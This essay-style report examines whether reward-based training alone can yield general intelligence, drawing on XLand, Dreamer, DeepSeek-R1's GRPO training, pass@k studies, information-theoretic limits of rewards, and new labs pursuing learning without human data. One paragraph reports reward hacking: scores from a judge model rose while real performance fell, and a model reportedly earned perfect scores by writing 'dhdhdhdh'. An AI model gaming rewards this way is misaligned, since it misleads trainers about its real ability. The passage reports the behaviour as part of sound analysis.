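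DeepMind tried to make agents more general by training them on many games at once. In 2021 it reported on agents trained in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds with ramps, blocks and movable objects. Each agent played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. After training, the agents could make progress in games they had never seen, including hide-and-seek. A 2023 successor had a memory and could work out a new task in a few attempts, about as quickly as people could. But all the new tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training, and no agent learned anything that would help it outside XLand.

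In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple extended this approach to a more realistic task. They trained a driving program on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, in which a copy of the program drove every car. The program used no human driving data, yet it beat specialised systems on three existing tests of simulated driving. But the researchers had to write rewards for reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in lane.

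The other result came from Dreamer, a system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. A player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground to find one. As in Avida, the designers rewarded easier steps along the way, giving one point for each of 12 milestones.

Dreamer learns to predict what it will see next and then practises within those predictions. Hafner and colleagues removed its learning signals one at a time to test which ones mattered. Performance depended mostly on learning to predict images, and much less on learning to predict rewards. Dreamer shows that a machine can master a long task without human data, but it is poor evidence that reward alone would have been enough.

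None of these systems learned to talk or do mathematics. A defender of *Reward is enough* can reasonably answer that nothing in the systems' environments required it, but the defender then lacks a positive example. Someone still has to build an environment in which learning to talk is the easiest way to get more reward.

### Starting from human text

A language model learns to produce language before its reward training begins. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported how much reward could add. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. This stage used no worked solutions.

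The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%. During training, its answers grew much longer and it increasingly went back to check its work, using words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often.

The method was GRPO. Each of the model's answers to a question gets a score of

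$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}},$$

and training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

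Reward training therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek calls the process "pure reinforcement learning", but the base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this earlier training let the base model produce plausible solutions for reward training to select from.

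The results depend heavily on the starting model. The same training produced no meaningful improvement when DeepSeek tried it on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Other developers later succeeded with small models, including one with 7 billion parameters that scored 56.4% on the 2024 AIME, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The same survey lists results for two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter base model. Reward training brought it to 47.0%, while imitating solutions written by DeepSeek's full R1 model brought it to 72.6%. But those solutions existed only because reward training had improved the larger R1 model. People do something similar when one person discovers something by trial and error and others learn it from a book.

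Some reported gains are also less reliable than they look. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one lucky answer raises a score by more than three percentage points. When *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several reward-trained versions of a small model, most showed no meaningful improvement. R1-Zero's gain is much too large for a few lucky answers to explain.

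### New abilities, or old ones used more reliably?

A model might score higher after reward training because it has learned something new, or because it more often does what it could already do. One way to tell is to allow many attempts at each problem and measure pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After reward training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 10% to 54%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model still solves only six.

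Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Reward-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that the base models could already produce all the reasoning paths the reward-trained models used, and that reward training had added no new reasoning abilities.

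Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. When another group counted an answer only if the reasoning was also right, reward-trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts. But guessing can't fully explain the pattern, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of being right.

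Longer training gave different results. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. However, the starting model had already been trained to imitate R1's solutions, so it did not start from scratch.

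Lifan Yuan and colleagues found evidence that reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has in new ways. They invented a set of functions for editing text, taught a model each one, and then rewarded it for working out the result of applying two in a row. The model learned to handle longer chains than any it had practised. A model trained on correct answers to the same problems, but not on its failures, didn't learn to do this.

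By June 2026, researchers were still trying to overcome this problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the usual form of reward training as mostly making existing solutions more frequent. Its method finds problems at the limit of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on them, and only then uses reward. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 in three families of models, but the new ideas came from the teacher.

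*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes evidence that too much training before the reward stage can make a model's answers too alike for GRPO to work well. Natural selection has a similar limit, because it can't act on a population that doesn't vary.

### Why the mathematical results of 2026 don't settle it

*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Claude later helped shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

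This is strong evidence that a model trained on human text can go well beyond what people have written, and it counts against the view that imitation would keep machines at the human level. But it isn't evidence that reward is enough by itself. Claude's pretraining gave it definitions, theorems and techniques that mathematicians had spent centuries developing, and a person posed the problem. A learner without human text would have to invent numbers, proof and complex analysis before it could understand the question.

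When DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to mathematics, it also began with pretraining, in this case on code and mathematical text. The program, AlphaProof, then practised on about 80 million formal problems, with a reward for finding a proof. Most of the problems were translations of ones that people had written.

Mathematics is also the subject where reward is most reliable, because a proof checker is almost impossible to fool. For other tasks, DeepSeek had to train a second model to score how helpful an answer was. In one run, those scores kept rising while the first model's performance in programming contests fell, so DeepSeek used such rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of training R1. In his interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy described a model that earned perfect scores from another model by writing "dhdhdhdh".

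### How much can a learner get from one reward?

Even a perfectly reliable reward carries little information. If a learner succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in learning whether it succeeded is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A result that you could have predicted is worth almost nothing, and a coin toss is worth one bit.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
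|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

When a learner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a success provides about ten bits of information, but nearly every attempt fails, and a failure provides almost no information because it was expected. With GRPO and 16 answers per question, more than 98% of questions at this success rate would produce no right answer and therefore no learning.

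Predicting text provides much more information than a single reward does. For a fairly good model, predicting each token is about as hard as guessing among eight equally likely options, which is three bits. A text of 10,000 tokens therefore provides about 30,000 bits. If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and gets a single reward, it receives at most one bit.

The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in 2025, estimating that the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The reduction is greater for longer tasks, because a model that works for a day before it gets a result uses far more computation to get the same bit of information than it would on a short task.

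DeepSeek's reward training of R1-Zero ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit, so the reward provided at most 670 kilobytes of information. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, at three bits each, provided about 5.5 terabytes, eight million times as much. Pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours and the reward training took 101,000, so the reward provided roughly 300,000 times less information per GPU-hour.

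Yet those 670 kilobytes, which cost about $202,000 to collect, raised the AIME score fivefold. This makes sense if reward mostly selected among abilities the model already had, because picking the best of a thousand approaches takes only ten bits. Bits of reward are also more useful on average than bits learned from text, since much of what a model learns from text is trivia, while every bit of reward concerns whether the model did what the trainer wanted.

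Karpathy also complains that the reward doesn't identify which steps led to it. If a model makes three wrong turns and still reaches the right answer, training makes the wrong turns more likely too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Averaging over many attempts removes much of this noise, but running them takes more computation.

AlphaZero avoided the worst of these problems. Playing against an equal opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half, where each result is most informative. Its search also suggests a better move in every position, so the network can learn from every move instead of once per game. The search works because a program can simulate chess moves instantly and exactly. Dreamer gets extra information from predicting images. A learner without human text therefore doesn't have to depend on the little information in rewards, but it needs some other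 plentiful source.

### Machines that search for better learners

People designed the learning algorithm in all of these examples, whereas evolution produced it in animals. Engineers have begun to automate parts of this design work. The clearest success is the reinforcement learning rule that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues found by automatic search in 2025.

The learning rule is itself a neural network. It takes a record of an agent's actions and the rewards that followed, and produces targets for the agent to learn towards. A population of agents used the rule to learn 57 Atari games, while an outer loop adjusted the rule to increase the agents' later reward. The outer loop used gradients to calculate these adjustments, whereas evolution would have had to try random changes. Training on a wider set of games produced a rule that worked better on games outside that set.

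The search for the Atari rule took 64 hours on 1,024 processor cores. At full speed, the cores could perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, almost 10^19 times less than the evolution anchor. The search needed so much less computation because people had already supplied the design of the agents' networks, the games, the gradients and the general form of a learning rule, whereas the equivalents of all these in nature had to evolve.

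Other researchers have returned to random mutation. In September 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to train language models with billions of parameters, testing only 30 mutants per round. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from about 10% to about 60%, compared with about 30% with GRPO. These experiments use evolution's method, but they fine-tune an existing learner instead of creating one, and 30 mutants are enough because the model is already pretrained.

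In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, a language model proposes mutations to a program, and the system uses an automatic test to choose which ones to keep. One of its discoveries shortened the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses, by about 1%. So machines can now improve some parts of the process that builds them. Nobody has yet automated the whole outer loop, from simple networks to a general learner, without human designs or human text.

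### Two companies try it without human data

David Silver, the lead author of *Reward is enough*, has started a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test the paper's idea. It plans to build what Silver calls a "superlearner", which will start with basic movement skills and go on to discover language, science and mathematics from its own experience. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led the investment, say the system will use no pretraining or imitation.

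The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round ever. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company hired six senior people in September, whom it calls cofounders. Oh will run its reinforcement learning. He and two of the others had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how much human data can help.

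Some of the investors openly rely on the argument from evolution. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues write that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate and only survival as feedback, yet produced minds capable of mathematics on about 20 watts. That figure is the power needed to run a brain, and doesn't include the hundreds of millions of years of animal life it took to evolve one. The people who discovered mathematics also learned to speak, count and write from other people.

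The money would buy only a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, $1.1 billion pays for 550 million hours. If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, the total is about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer chips would increase this several times. At the central estimate for the brain, 8 × 10^26 FLOP is around 800 human lifetimes of computation, but it is 10^14 times less than the evolution anchor. Silver's plan can therefore work only if his team supplies a learning algorithm that replaces most of what evolution had to search for.

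Ineffable hasn't published anything yet. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the company had no product when it announced a computing deal with Google Cloud in June. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, written after the September hires, found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations. It forecasts a first public result in November 2027, with a wide range on either side, and gives a 51% chance that the result will be in games or simulated environments.

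A much better test than another game would be whether agents that had never been exposed to human language developed one of their own and used it to reason about new problems. Another success in games would add little to what AlphaZero and XLand have shown. If the agents failed the language test, the result would be harder to interpret than a success, because the cause might be the algorithm, the simulated world or a lack of computation.

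Richard Sutton, who supervised Silver's doctorate, has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. He and Javed hope to give it a trillion parameters. At its best efficiency, an H100 chip would perform about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second on 20 watts, one thirty-fifth of the central estimate for the brain, so they need much better hardware or a much more efficient algorithm.

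Sutton and Javed disagree with training mainly in human-built simulations, which is what Ineffable appears to be planning. They told Sequoia Capital that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, an idea they call the big world hypothesis. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To train it in simulation, engineers would first have to work out how echoes behave, then correct the simulation whenever it turned out to be wrong. He would rather have the drone learn its own model of the world and keep correcting it. But real experience comes no faster than real time, while AlphaZero played more than a thousand games of chess a second.

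An agent that learns throughout its life must also keep its ability to learn, which ordinary neural networks lose. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell apart one pair of image types after another. Accuracy fell from 89% on early pairs to 77% by the two-thousandth, about the same as that of a much simpler linear model. They prevented the decline by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values. This work predates Oak Lab, which doesn't appear to have published any results.
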